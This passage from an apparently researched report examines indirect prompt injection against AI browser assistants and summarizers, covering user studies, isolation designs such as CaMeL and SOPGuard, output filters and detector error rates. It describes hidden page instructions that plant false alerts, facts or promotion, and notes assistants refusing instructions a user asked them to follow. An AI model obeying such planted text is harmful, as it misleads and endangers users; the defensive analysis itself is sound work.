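Li and colleagues report what people noticed but not whether they then used the answer. The nearest evidence on that comes from research on covert promotion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote.

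| What participants used | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that listed promoted books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with orders to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

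The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias was given a zero, and most people scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who faced the unlabeled persuasion reported any bias, but those who did were 80.1% accurate in guessing which books it favored.

Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. People chose promoted books 38.8 percentage points more often than with the search engine when the persuasion wasn't hidden, and 18.3 points more often when it was. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may face the same trade-off.

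The labels had much less effect on what people chose. Salvi and colleagues found that the share choosing a promoted book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant, even though these participants knew in advance that the assistant would promote some books.

It may not have been a mistake, though. The researchers chose the promoted books at random, so they were no worse than the others, and a reader can accept a sponsored suggestion because the book sounds good. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. A reader would have a much stronger reason to ignore a security alert if a label said that a stranger had written it.

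The researchers here also had more control over the assistants than injected text usually gives an attacker. They wrote the assistants' instructions and could steer the whole conversation, while an attacker's web page may affect only one answer.

### When the original is in view

People can correct a slanted summary if they read what it summarizes. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made positive and negative versions of Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews for four products, including a camera and a dog leash. In the negative camera summary, for instance, the autofocus was slow instead of fast. The 278 participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading the seller's description, again after reading either the summary or four real reviews, and a third time after reading whichever of the two they hadn't yet seen.

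The summary moved the average rating 0.64 points toward the summary's own sentiment. It had much more effect on people who saw it before the reviews. For these people, the study's regression implies that a negative summary lowered the rating by about 1.5 points and a positive one raised it by about 0.3, so criticizing a competitor's product may work better than praising one's own. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews, regardless of which they saw first.

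Participants also underestimated the summary's influence. It influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%. This is a milder failure to notice, because they knew they were reading an AI summary and said they preferred the reviews, yet the summary still affected their judgment.

The experiment showed every participant the reviews, but a user who asks for a summary usually wants to avoid reading the original. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis, which found that Google users were less likely to click links when an AI summary appeared. Part of that difference may come from the kind of search. According to Li and Aral, Google showed AI answers for 49% of questions but only 4% of searches for a particular site, where people already intend to click.

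Citations make checking easier, but they also reassure people who don't check. In Li and Aral's experiment, reference links raised participants' trust in AI answers, and invalid or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Participants who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but across the AI answers, participants who trusted them more spent less time evaluating them.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed participants a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the irrelevant citations, or people who already distrusted an answer may have been more likely to check.

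### When checking can't help

Even a careful reader may have no way to discover the manipulation. In the Trail of Bits attack with the false Moon landing, the cover story about butterflies gave the reader no reason to open the document.

An assistant can also give a false answer without showing anything the user could check it against. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the attack added $10 to a rival's fare in a comparison of ride services. The inflated fare looks like any other, so a user would have to look up the rival's price to find the error.

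Opening the source helps only if it visibly differs from the answer. A traveler who opens the ferry page with the hidden instruction sees the correct number. If the page itself shows the fraudster's number, the check seems to confirm the answer.

### Labels, warnings and previews

A label has no effect on people who don't see it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), AI summaries were labeled in small type, and about 20% of participants were wrong about whether their results page had included one. Only 24% of people given Li and colleagues' opening disclaimer noticed it.

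Marks that show how confident the model is can make readers more doubtful without making them check more. Li and Aral colored parts of some answers to show high or low certainty. Participants trusted these answers less, whether the colors marked only low certainty or both high and low, but they also clicked less and spent less time on them. A model may also be highly confident about a number it has copied correctly from a fraudulent page. Explaining how AI search works had no average effect on trust, although it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI.

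Interrupting people worked better, but mainly in tasks where they could easily check the answer. These are the shares who noticed something unusual in four of Li and colleagues' tasks:

| Task | Disclaimer | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Comparing transport | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

The attack on the cover letters left a German spelling of "university" in an English text, which is easy to see once an alert makes someone look. If the tables give the correct size of the alert group, only about 20 people did each task with an alert, so 50% is about ten people. The alert appeared when there was a real attack, but a product would have to detect the attack first, and people might learn to dismiss its alerts if many were false.

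Trail of Bits suggests showing users a preview of the exact text the model receives, including any text hidden on the page. It doubts that people would read long previews, and warns that blind approval would turn them into "security theater". It still thinks previews could be useful for short texts, or alongside software that flags suspicious passages.

Trail of Bits didn't test previews on users, but the results for other warnings support its doubts. A preview of a three-line email with a hidden sentence would be about as easy to check as the cover letter. To check a preview of a long report, users would have to do the work they wanted the assistant to do. If the visible text is false, as on the second ferry page, the preview shows the same false text.

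Warnings that people see but don't act on may do harm. Participants who missed an attack despite the reminders or alerts often reported more trust in AI systems afterwards. One IT professional who had missed the attack told Li and colleagues that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A preview that users approve without reading could reassure them in the same way.

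## Tests of context isolation

Warnings and previews rely on readers to catch a manipulated answer, and most readers in the experiments missed it. Context isolation tries to limit the damage before the model writes anything, by keeping outside material apart from instructions or limiting what that material can influence. Researchers have tested designs ranging from simple markers to separate models, but they have mostly counted hijacked actions and leaked data, which doesn't show whether the answers users saw were true.

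### Leaving text out

A product can limit what the model reads. Someone who wants a summary of an article doesn't need the comments in the page's code or white text on a white background, so the product can discard both with little loss. But discarding all hidden text would also remove useful text that some pages, such as many FAQs, show only after a click.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) compared seven browser assistants in late January and early February 2026, using small test pages on two domains. The assistants in Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Comet and Brave did not read hidden page elements, but Atlas and Claude for Chrome did. Firefox was the strictest. When a user clicked its page-summary button, it sent the model only the tab's title and the page's main text, and displayed the whole request in the chat window. About three months later, Permiso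 still got a false security alert into a ChatGPT summary requested through Firefox, because the attacker's words were in the main text.

A product can also leave out visible text by strangers, if it can identify that text. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) discusses a design called Untrusted Content Masking, in which the site's owner or a language model labels the parts of a page that hold untrusted content, such as reviews. A single wrong label raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a prompt-based defense. Masking also has a drawback for shoppers who want to know what the reviewers think.

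Another option is to withhold any page that looks like an attack. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five detection programs on pages from five categories, including Reddit and GitHub, with 100 hostile and 100 clean pages in each. None was reliable:

- WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the hostile pages, but raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of the clean ones, depending on the category.
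- WARD missed at most 2%, with false alarms on 26% to 47%.
- DataSentinel raised no false alarms in three categories, where it missed 98% to 100% of the hostile pages.

The clean pages came from the real web and the hostile ones were apparently synthetic, so the detectors may have responded partly to that difference. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions on about one page in 124,000, so in ordinary browsing even a detector with a 6% false alarm rate would withhold some 7,400 clean pages for each page that contained an instruction.

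### Marking outside text

Spotlighting means marking outside text, for instance with delimiters or a special character between the words, and telling the model not to take instructions from it. The model can still read everything, so it loses little usefulness. Parker lists spotlighting among Chrome's defenses. In Panthi and colleagues' experiment with pasted text, explicit markers reduced errors in nearly every model, which supports the basic idea.

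Comet lacked even this separation in the summer of 2025. Chaikin and Sahib report that it passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. Perplexity made a first fix within two days of their report, but a retest the next day showed it was incomplete. The attack seemed to fail on August 13, but tests after publication showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed the problem. Chaikin and Sahib recommend separating the page from the request, but warn that even then the model's output could still be unsafe.

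### Training and separate channels

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's rules first, the user's request second and text from a page last. They include examples of planted instructions in the training so that the model learns to ignore them. Google has added known attacks to Gemini's training, according to Parker.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran a simple check of this training by asking each assistant to do what a page instructed. Atlas did so in its Agent Mode, which lets it act for the user. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini refused, in at least one case because their rules forbade following instructions embedded in web content. The refusals show that the models distinguished the page from the user, but they also meant refusing something the user had asked for. Someone who wants help with a tax form may need an assistant to follow the instructions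 on the page.

Published defenses have performed worse against attackers who adapt to them, which is one reason Roesner and Kohlbrenner call model-level protection an arms race.

Separate input channels give the model a signal that the attacker can't reproduce by typing. StruQ, which Iqbal cites, reserves different parts of the input for the request and the data and trains the model to obey only the request. Iqbal says it reduces attacks without eliminating them. ASIDE provides another such signal by rotating embeddings, but researchers have tested it only on fairly small models. Parker's account of Chrome doesn't mention a separate channel.

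### Developers' measured rates

OpenAI's rates of about 3% to 4% for its GPT-5.6 models and the 2.0% reported for Claude Opus 5 don't measure how often a finished browser displays a false answer.

Google tests Chrome itself. Its software builds hostile sites from researcher-written attacks, uses language models to produce more, and runs Chrome's agent against them. Engineers use the attacks' success rate to judge each change to the defenses. However, Parker gives no rates and says the tests prioritize lasting harm, such as unwanted payments and stolen passwords. A low success rate on those tests wouldn't necessarily mean a low rate of false summaries.

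A single rate for the complete product combines the effects of the model's training, the markers, the filters and the limits on websites. To show how much isolation contributes, a developer would have to publish results for the same browser and the same attacks with each defense switched off in turn.

### A reading model in quarantine

Stronger designs divide the work between two models. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and can use tools but never receives untrusted content. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. An instruction hidden in an email can corrupt the second model's output, but that model can't send anything.

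CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from. It works as follows, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026):

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email or page, the quarantined model extracts it.
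4. The interpreter stores the fact as a tagged value, and the tag determines what the program may do with it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against written policies.

In CaMeL, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can change a value but not the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, a common set of tests for agents, CaMeL was substantially more secure, with a modest loss of usefulness, than three simple defenses: spotlighting, removing tools that the task doesn't need, and repeating the user's request after the outside text.

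The tags matter as much as the division between the models. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) examines a program that replies to an email when private notes are also available. Without tags, an injected instruction makes the quarantined model quote the notes, and the program sends them to the attacker. With tags, the interpreter blocks the reply whatever the quarantined model does, but in this example it would also block a legitimate reply. Blocking the reply can still leak information if the attacker sees the blocked message, but not if the attacker sees only the name of the blocked tool.

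A policy may also protect one part of an action and leave another exposed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a case in which the subject and body of an email must come from trusted sources, but the quarantined model extracts the recipient's address from an untrusted message. The injected instruction fails and the correct email is sent. However, an attacker who put a false address in the untrusted message could presumably have that email sent to the wrong person.

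The planner also can't handle every request, because some tasks take their steps from the untrusted text. For example, an assistant that installs a program by following a web page's instructions can't write the whole plan before reading the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this limit for agents that operate a computer. It also says that the dual design doesn't necessarily protect against manipulated data, and its own version adds redundancy inside the quarantined model.

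### A false product claim in a quarantined design

Suppose a shopper is looking at an electric heater and asks, "Does this switch itself off if it falls over?" The seller's page says it does, which is false. A design like CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. The planning model, which hasn't seen the page, writes a program that fetches the page, puts the shopper's question to the quarantined model and displays the reply.
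2. The interpreter fetches the page.
3. The quarantined model finds the seller's claim and returns the string "Yes, it switches off within a second."
4. The interpreter tags the string as coming from the seller's page and checks the policies. They forbid using such a string to send an email or make a payment, but the program does neither.
5. The assistant displays the string, and the shopper leaves the heater on near the curtains.

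Every component worked as designed. The reading model passed no instructions to the planning model, and no forbidden action occurred. The false information was in the value the shopper had asked for.

The result is no better if the visible page is accurate but a hidden sentence tells assistants to claim that the heater switches itself off. Because the quarantined model has no tools, the hidden sentence cannot make it buy ten heaters, but it can still make the model falsely answer "yes".

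A policy could forbid the display of untrusted strings, but that would rule out almost every summary. Write R(q, d) for the reading model's reply to question q about page d. Complete protection of the display from the page would require

R(q, d) = R(q, d′) for every pair of pages d and d′

An assistant that met this condition would give the same answer about every heater. Software can often prevent untrusted text from influencing an email or a payment, but a user who asks about a page wants the page to influence the answer.

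Restricting the form of the reply would help with some harms. If the program accepts only "yes" or "no", the page can't add a fake security alert, an insult or a link. However, the program would still accept the false "yes", and it couldn't give the shopper a summary. The assistant could also use the tag to display "according to the seller", which would give the shopper a reason to check a safety claim elsewhere. This label wouldn't show whether the seller wrote the claim or a hidden instruction produced it.

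### Tracking origins through the browser

Wang and colleagues' system, SOPGuard, applies source tags to a browser. It uses the web's definition of an origin, which combines the protocol (such as https), the host name and the port number. When the assistant reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin. When the assistant derives something new from several texts, the result receives all their labels:

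origins(result) = origins(text 1) ∪ origins(text 2) ∪ …

Before the assistant types the result into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it stops and asks the user.

Without SOPGuard, injected text often got browser agents to copy private data from one site to another. This happened in 99 of 150 runs on ChatGPT Atlas. When the researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source browser, the rate fell to zero in their tests. Usefulness didn't change by a statistically significant amount, and tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer.

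The labels depend on a model's judgment, because SOPGuard asks the agent which earlier texts it used. The sources named by the two stronger models had an average overlap of at least 0.955 with human labels, where 1 is a perfect match. Labeling every result with every page the agent had seen would avoid that judgment, but would lead to many unnecessary questions for the user.

SOPGuard checks what the assistant writes into web pages, but not what it tells the user. If the shopper asks about the heater, SOPGuard labels the false answer with the seller's origin but gives no warning. In one test without an attack, the researchers asked BrowserOS to summarize a page containing a frame (a page embedded in another page) from a different site and type the summary into a box. The embedded site's content appeared in the box in every run. SOPGuard would flag the typing, but a summary mixing the two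 sites' content could still appear in the chat panel without a warning.

An origin also doesn't always identify who wrote something. A stranger's review on a shop's page has the shop's origin. The HashJack instructions came after the "#" in the addresses of genuine sites, and they had those sites' origins because that part of an address doesn't affect the origin. The problem is less visible with advertising and analytics scripts, because the browser treats whatever they write into a page as the site's own. Iqbal recorded which scripts created or changed the elements of 1,270 real pages and found that the browser's usual attribution missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed.

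### Limits on which sites an assistant may use

Google's design for Chrome keeps two lists of sites for each task. The assistant may read sites on the first list, and may both read and act on sites on the second. A separate gating function, which receives no web content, decides which sites are relevant. If a frame comes from a site on neither list, the model never receives its text, so an advertisement from such a site couldn't add a false warning to a summary of the surrounding article.

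Parker wrote in December 2025 that Chrome initially tracked only the sites on which the agent could act, but it is the restriction on reading that would protect displayed answers. Chrome's other new safeguard, a second model called the User Alignment Critic, reviews proposed actions and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal, so it has nothing to veto when the assistant states something false without taking an action.

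Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests about two months later suggest that browser makers had not agreed on what an assistant should read. They tested Atlas in two modes.

| Assistant | Frames from other sites | Tabs from other sites | Earlier chats from other tabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo in Brave | No | With permission | No |
| Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | Yes |
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
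| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes |

The table records only what the assistants did in the tests, and they may be capable of more. A "no" may result from the browser's design, which an attacker can't bypass with a prompt, or from the model's behavior, which a better prompt might change. Firefox's result is clearly due to design, since the displayed request contained no frame text. The cause is less clear for Atlas, which without Agent Mode sometimes included frame text in early tests but not in the official ones.

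The last column is the most relevant to false answers. When asked about a fictional Alice's favorite animals, Comet combined facts from pages the researchers had visited earlier on different sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that a hostile page could add a false fact to such a memory without injecting any instructions. For example, a user might ask the assistant about a fake bank site while visiting it, then later ask for the bank's phone number. The assistant might recognize the site as fake at first but later fail to connect the number with that site. The researchers didn't demonstrate such a false answer, though Atlas did confuse information from different tabs.

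The University of Washington announced that four of the seven browsers create ways around the same-origin policy. In their online guide to the study, Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider Brave, Edge and Firefox more secure and warn particularly against Claude for Chrome, which can run its own code in web pages. This ranking concerns theft and hijacked actions, but an assistant with few powers can still repeat a false statement. In the HashJack tests, Copilot in Edge displayed the attacker's text and Claude for Chrome didn't.

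Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule, based on how many origins have contributed text to the conversation:

- With no origin in the conversation, the assistant may send requests anywhere.
- With one, it may send requests only to that origin.
- With several, it may send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

Each file counts as a separate origin. Web search counts as several origins, so the assistant may search only before it has read anything else. The rule would stop a hostile page from sending a user's private messages to another site. It wouldn't have stopped the false claim about Yuri Gagarin, which needed only one document and no further request. Trail of Bits itself notes that injection alone can plant false information in a conversation.

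The rule could even make a false answer harder to correct. After reading the page with the wrong ferry number, a traveler's assistant couldn't search for the number elsewhere. The traveler would have to start a new conversation and ask again, but nothing on the page would give them a reason to suspect the number was wrong.

Trail of Bits also suggests running the assistant's tools in a separate browser that isn't signed in to the user's accounts. This would protect private data, but the assistant could no longer read the user's orders or messages unless the user signed in again.

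### INTACT and reading one element at a time

INTACT, which Iqbal published in October 2026, separates the elements of a single page, such as headings, links and text fields. It first records who created or changed each element. A model then selects the section of the page that the task needs and considers its elements one by one. Each decision uses the user's request, one element and a log of earlier steps, but no text from any other element. The model can propose an action only on that element. Ordinary software then checks that the element allows the action, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

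Iqbal added one attack to each of 1,091 real pages and told the model to behave as if the attacker had persuaded it. A conventional planner, which read the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of the attacks. INTACT's planner let 12.8% through, and those could do no more than trigger a request for the user's consent.

The protection depended on where the attacker wanted the assistant to act. Attacks that used a planted note to make the assistant click something else succeeded in 8 of 545 cases. When the target was the attacker's own field or button, 132 of 546 attacks succeeded, mostly by leading the planner to propose clicking a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. INTACT copied the page data that the attacker wanted in only one case, in which the model guessed a single word.

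The design increased median planning time from 2.5 to 83 seconds and roughly doubled the cost of a task. Iqbal estimates that running the decisions in parallel would reduce the time to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version.

The reported loss of usefulness, 3.7% of tasks, is probably too low. It counts the 40 tasks for which a language model judged only the conventional plan appropriate. The model couldn't decide on about a third of the plans, and nobody carried out any of the plans. It rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones.

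The study excluded requests that end in a summary or explanation, though reading elements separately could still help with those. On the ferry page with a hidden instruction, the model would read the visible number without the hidden sentence and could report it correctly. But INTACT's planner can't compare values from different elements, and a summary needs a step that combines them. INTACT also assumes that the site's owner is honest, so it doesn't cover a seller who lies about a heater.

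### Harms that isolation stops and leaves

No study has tested these designs against all the kinds of unsafe output. The table shows the results expected from their mechanisms if the designs work as intended.

| Kind of harm | What isolation can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and phishing | A fake alert from an advertisement or an unrelated tab | A fake alert in the email or page the user asked about |
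| False facts | A hidden order that changes a fact stated elsewhere on the page | A false statement in the source itself |
| Dangerous guidance | A dose or instruction planted by an unrelated site | Harmful advice in the page the user asked about |
| Covert promotion | A seller's text altering the description of a rival's product | Exaggerated praise on the seller's own page |
| Abusive content | Insults from a source the task doesn't need | Insults in the text the user wants summarized |
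| Omission or a cover story | One source suppressing the contents of another | A source that leaves out the important point |
| Data theft through the answer | Private text in a link, if the reading model never receives that text | A leak when the request requires private and hostile text together |

Several entries in the middle column depend on reading each source separately, but a comparison has to combine them. If an assistant is comparing four sleeping bags, four quarantined readings would stop one seller's page from changing what the assistant extracts about the other three. The model that writes the final ranking would still receive all four replies, and one of them could contain the seller's praise or an instruction to put that bag first. Limiting each reply to a price, a weight and a temperature rating would remove the praise and the instruction, but it would also remove other details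 the buyer might want, and the seller could still lie about the temperature rating.

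## Tests of output filtering

Isolation can't remove a false claim from the page the user asked about, so some products also inspect the answer. Output filtering checks, alters or blocks an answer after the model writes it and before the user sees it or can click on it. Some checks handle only links and images. Others look for signs of fraud or injection in the text, or compare the answer with the user's request and the source. Companies often describe these filters together with tools that inspect the incoming page or email, and much of the published testing covers the incoming text.

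### Controls on links and images

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains how Gemini handles links and images in Gmail and Google's office programs. A sanitizer program finds images with outside addresses and doesn't display them. Google also checks links with Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces a suspicious link with the words "suspicious link removed" while keeping the rest of Gemini's summary.

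The image rule doesn't depend on judging which images are dangerous, so an attacker can't get around it with better wording. The link rule works only if Google recognizes the address as suspicious, which is harder when a fraudster has just set up the site. Neither rule would remove the phone number from Gmail's false password warning.

An outside test by the security company Tenable supports Google's account. Gemini sent links through a google.com address, cut suspicious answers short and sometimes refused to respond. In *The Trifecta*, Tenable then looked for a way to send data out through the assistant's tools, which controls on the displayed answer don't cover.

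Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defenses, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which only make success less likely. It counts its blocks on Markdown images and certain untrusted links as deterministic. In May 2023, Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from loading most images by using a content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load material from, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. But the security company Checkmarx says Microsoft didn't commit to fixing a leak through images in Copilot Chat because it didn't consider the leak a vulnerability. These accounts may concern different Copilot products or different dates, but either way, a user can't assume that a block in one Microsoft product applies in another.

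OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT depends on whether an exact address is already public. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the process:

1. A crawler records addresses on the public web, without access to any user's conversations.
2. Before ChatGPT loads a page or image automatically, it looks for the exact address in that record.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it.
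4. If not, ChatGPT tries a different site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

An address containing a user's login code won't be in the record, because nobody has published it. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites instead, but a trusted site can redirect its visitors to an attacker's. OpenAI also worried that frequent false alarms would train people to click through warnings. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, in some cases the user sees the exact information that would leave the conversation and has to approve it.

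OpenAI acknowledges that the rule doesn't make a page's content trustworthy. A phishing page satisfies the rule once the crawler has found it. A tracking image might also satisfy it if its address appears on a public page, which could explain why ChatGPT still loaded Permiso's images three months after OpenAI described the rule.

The table compares these controls with the ones that Simonovich saw in Chrome and Edge during the HashJack tests.

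| Control | Harm it reduces | What still reaches the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Workspace removes suspicious links | Visits to phishing sites that Google recognizes | False statements, phone numbers and links to unrecognized sites |
| Gemini in Workspace blocks outside images | Tracking, QR codes and data theft without a click | All text |
| Gemini in Chrome often turns a link into a Google search | Direct visits to the attacker's site | The false dose or share news, and search results that may include the attacker's site |
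| Copilot in Edge asks before opening a link | Hasty clicks | The false dose or share news, and the link itself if the user agrees |
| ChatGPT checks whether an address is public | Private data leaking through an address | Misleading text and links to public phishing pages |

Products also prompt users for confirmation before some actions. Gemini may do so before deleting calendar events, and Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user must approve and send it. These prompts don't protect a user who acts on a false answer.

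A source label is a milder control that leaves the link in place and shows where it came from. Permiso found no such labels in ChatGPT's page summaries. A renderer could mark any address that also appears on the page as "link from this page". This matching works for links because changing an address usually breaks it, but it works less well for sentences, which the model rewords and combines. The label also has to appear outside the model's output area, or an attacker could get the model to write a reassuring label. Even a genuine label may have little effect. "Sponsored" labels, for example, barely changed which books people chose.

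All these controls have to run before the browser displays the answer. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the software sanitized the answer only after the browser had begun displaying it, too late to stop private data from leaking.

The obvious remedy is to hold the answer back until the check is complete, but this delays the answer. If a model takes eight seconds to write an answer and the user normally sees the first words after one second, a filter that needs the complete answer increases that wait to eight seconds plus the time for the check. A program can check a link as soon as the address is complete, so link controls add less delay than a check on the meaning of the whole answer. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists delay and false alarms among the drawbacks of its recommended defenses but gives no figures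 for either.

### Classifiers in Gemini and Copilot

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as harmless and malicious. It usually produces a score, and the product acts if the score is above a chosen threshold.

Google's classifiers check emails and files for malicious instructions before Gemini answers, so that Gemini can exclude any that have them. If the classifiers find malicious instructions in all the material, Gemini gives no answer. A further reasoning step can still block an answer that gets past the classifiers. In Google Docs, the user then sees a yellow banner and a statement that Gemini's response has been removed.

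Blocking can also withhold legitimate content. Google warns that Gemini may refuse to summarize a group of emails if one of them is malicious. This protects the user from a false warning, but it could let a stranger disable the summary by sending one crude injection. Excluding only the malicious email avoids that problem, as long as the classifier identifies it correctly.

Microsoft's classifier, Prompt Shields, also inspects text before the model answers. Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new techniques appear. It only detects attacks, so the application has to block the material or respond in some other way. Two applications that use it could therefore show their users different outputs.

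Neither company's account of these products gives detection rates. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a sensible way to measure them. Google collects new attacks, generates variants, retrains its classifiers on some of the variants and keeps others for testing. It then runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other programs with and without a defense switched on. Gavish says that training has made Gemini much better at ignoring injected instructions, but he gives no figures for the improvement or for how often a false statement still reaches the user.

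Attackers can also target the classifier. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) concerns phishing detectors that use a language model to judge a web page by its address, code and screenshot. The page can contain instructions to the detector, just as it can to an assistant. The paper proposes telling the model that the page is untrusted, checking important judgments against a list of approved sites, and rejecting any verdict in the wrong format. These measures make manipulation less likely but do not eliminate it. For example, the format check would accept a false verdict of "safe" if it were correctly formatted.

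### Detection rates and false alarms

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't score well by recognizing a suspicious topic or layout. Most of the injections came from real pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026.

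The table gives results for four detectors that received each page's HTML code. The detection rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | Injected pages caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |

Haiku caught as many injections as the best detector, but it also flagged two-thirds of the clean pages. Ordinary pages contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, and a detector has to distinguish these from instructions meant to manipulate an assistant.

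The researchers trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model, on 29,500 of the pairs and tested it on the remaining 9,175. The large models were not trained on the pairs, so the comparison favors BrowseSafe-Guard. Its false alarm rate rose to 7.4% when it received the pages as Markdown. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, which has an interest in a cheap, fast detector for its own browser.

Some models recognized an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a user's task. A separate check can therefore be useful even if the model that wrote the answer also performs it.

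A good score on one collection of attacks may not carry over to another. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, retested fifteen released detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless text. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and programming answers with injected instructions, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo, where the attacks are in the results of an agent's tools. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA examples, which probably explains most of the gap. The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% there but 37.7% on BIPIA.

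False alarms also add up over a task. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results on AgentDojo, including a message confirming a password change. Most tasks use several results, and one flag stops a task, so PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

These tests provide little evidence about how well filters catch misleading prose. Chen and colleagues kept only pages with an instruction meant to redirect the assistant. All the AgentDojo attacks in Liu's test aim at actions, such as sending money. BIPIA does include instructions that change the answer, for instance by reversing its letters, but an instruction to write backwards is much easier to spot than a wrong number. *WAInjectBench* (2025) includes some attacks without explicit instructions. Detectors caught 40% to 71% of the attacks in some groups and 0% to 8% in others. The groups with low detection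 rates included attacks both with and without explicit instructions, so the lack of an instruction can't fully explain the misses.

*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) addresses false prose more directly, by testing whether a detector can recognize poisoned documents before a model answers from them. On overt poisoning, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct, was 96.8%. When the attacker edited a fact within a genuine document, the poisoning was nearly undetectable. Each run contained only 15 poisoned samples, so the exact score is uncertain, but the contrast makes sense because editing a fact leaves the document's style and structure unchanged.

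### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant writes one million summaries and 100 of them are poisoned. If the filter detects 95% of poisoned summaries and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, it will flag 95 poisoned summaries and 9,999 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 poisoned summaries | 95 | 5 |
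| 999,900 clean summaries | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter raises 10,094 alerts, of which 95 are real:

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Someone who reads 20 summaries a day would see a false alarm about every five days and a correct one about every year and a half, after dismissing about a hundred false ones. If the filter blocks summaries instead of adding a warning, it blocks 9,999 good summaries to stop 95 bad ones. That might be worthwhile if the bad summaries contain false login pages, but not if they contain something harmless, such as pirate jokes.

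For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. None of the four detectors in the table from Chen and colleagues comes near that. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 14.3% would produce about 143,000 false alarms in this example. One hundred poisoned summaries is a high assumption for ordinary browsing, since Khodayari and colleagues found instructions on only about eight pages in a million.

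A company can make each alert more likely to be real by flagging a summary only when two filters agree. If the second filter had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, the pair would catch about 90 of the 100 poisoned summaries and raise about 100 false alarms, so nearly half the alerts would be real. But filters trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

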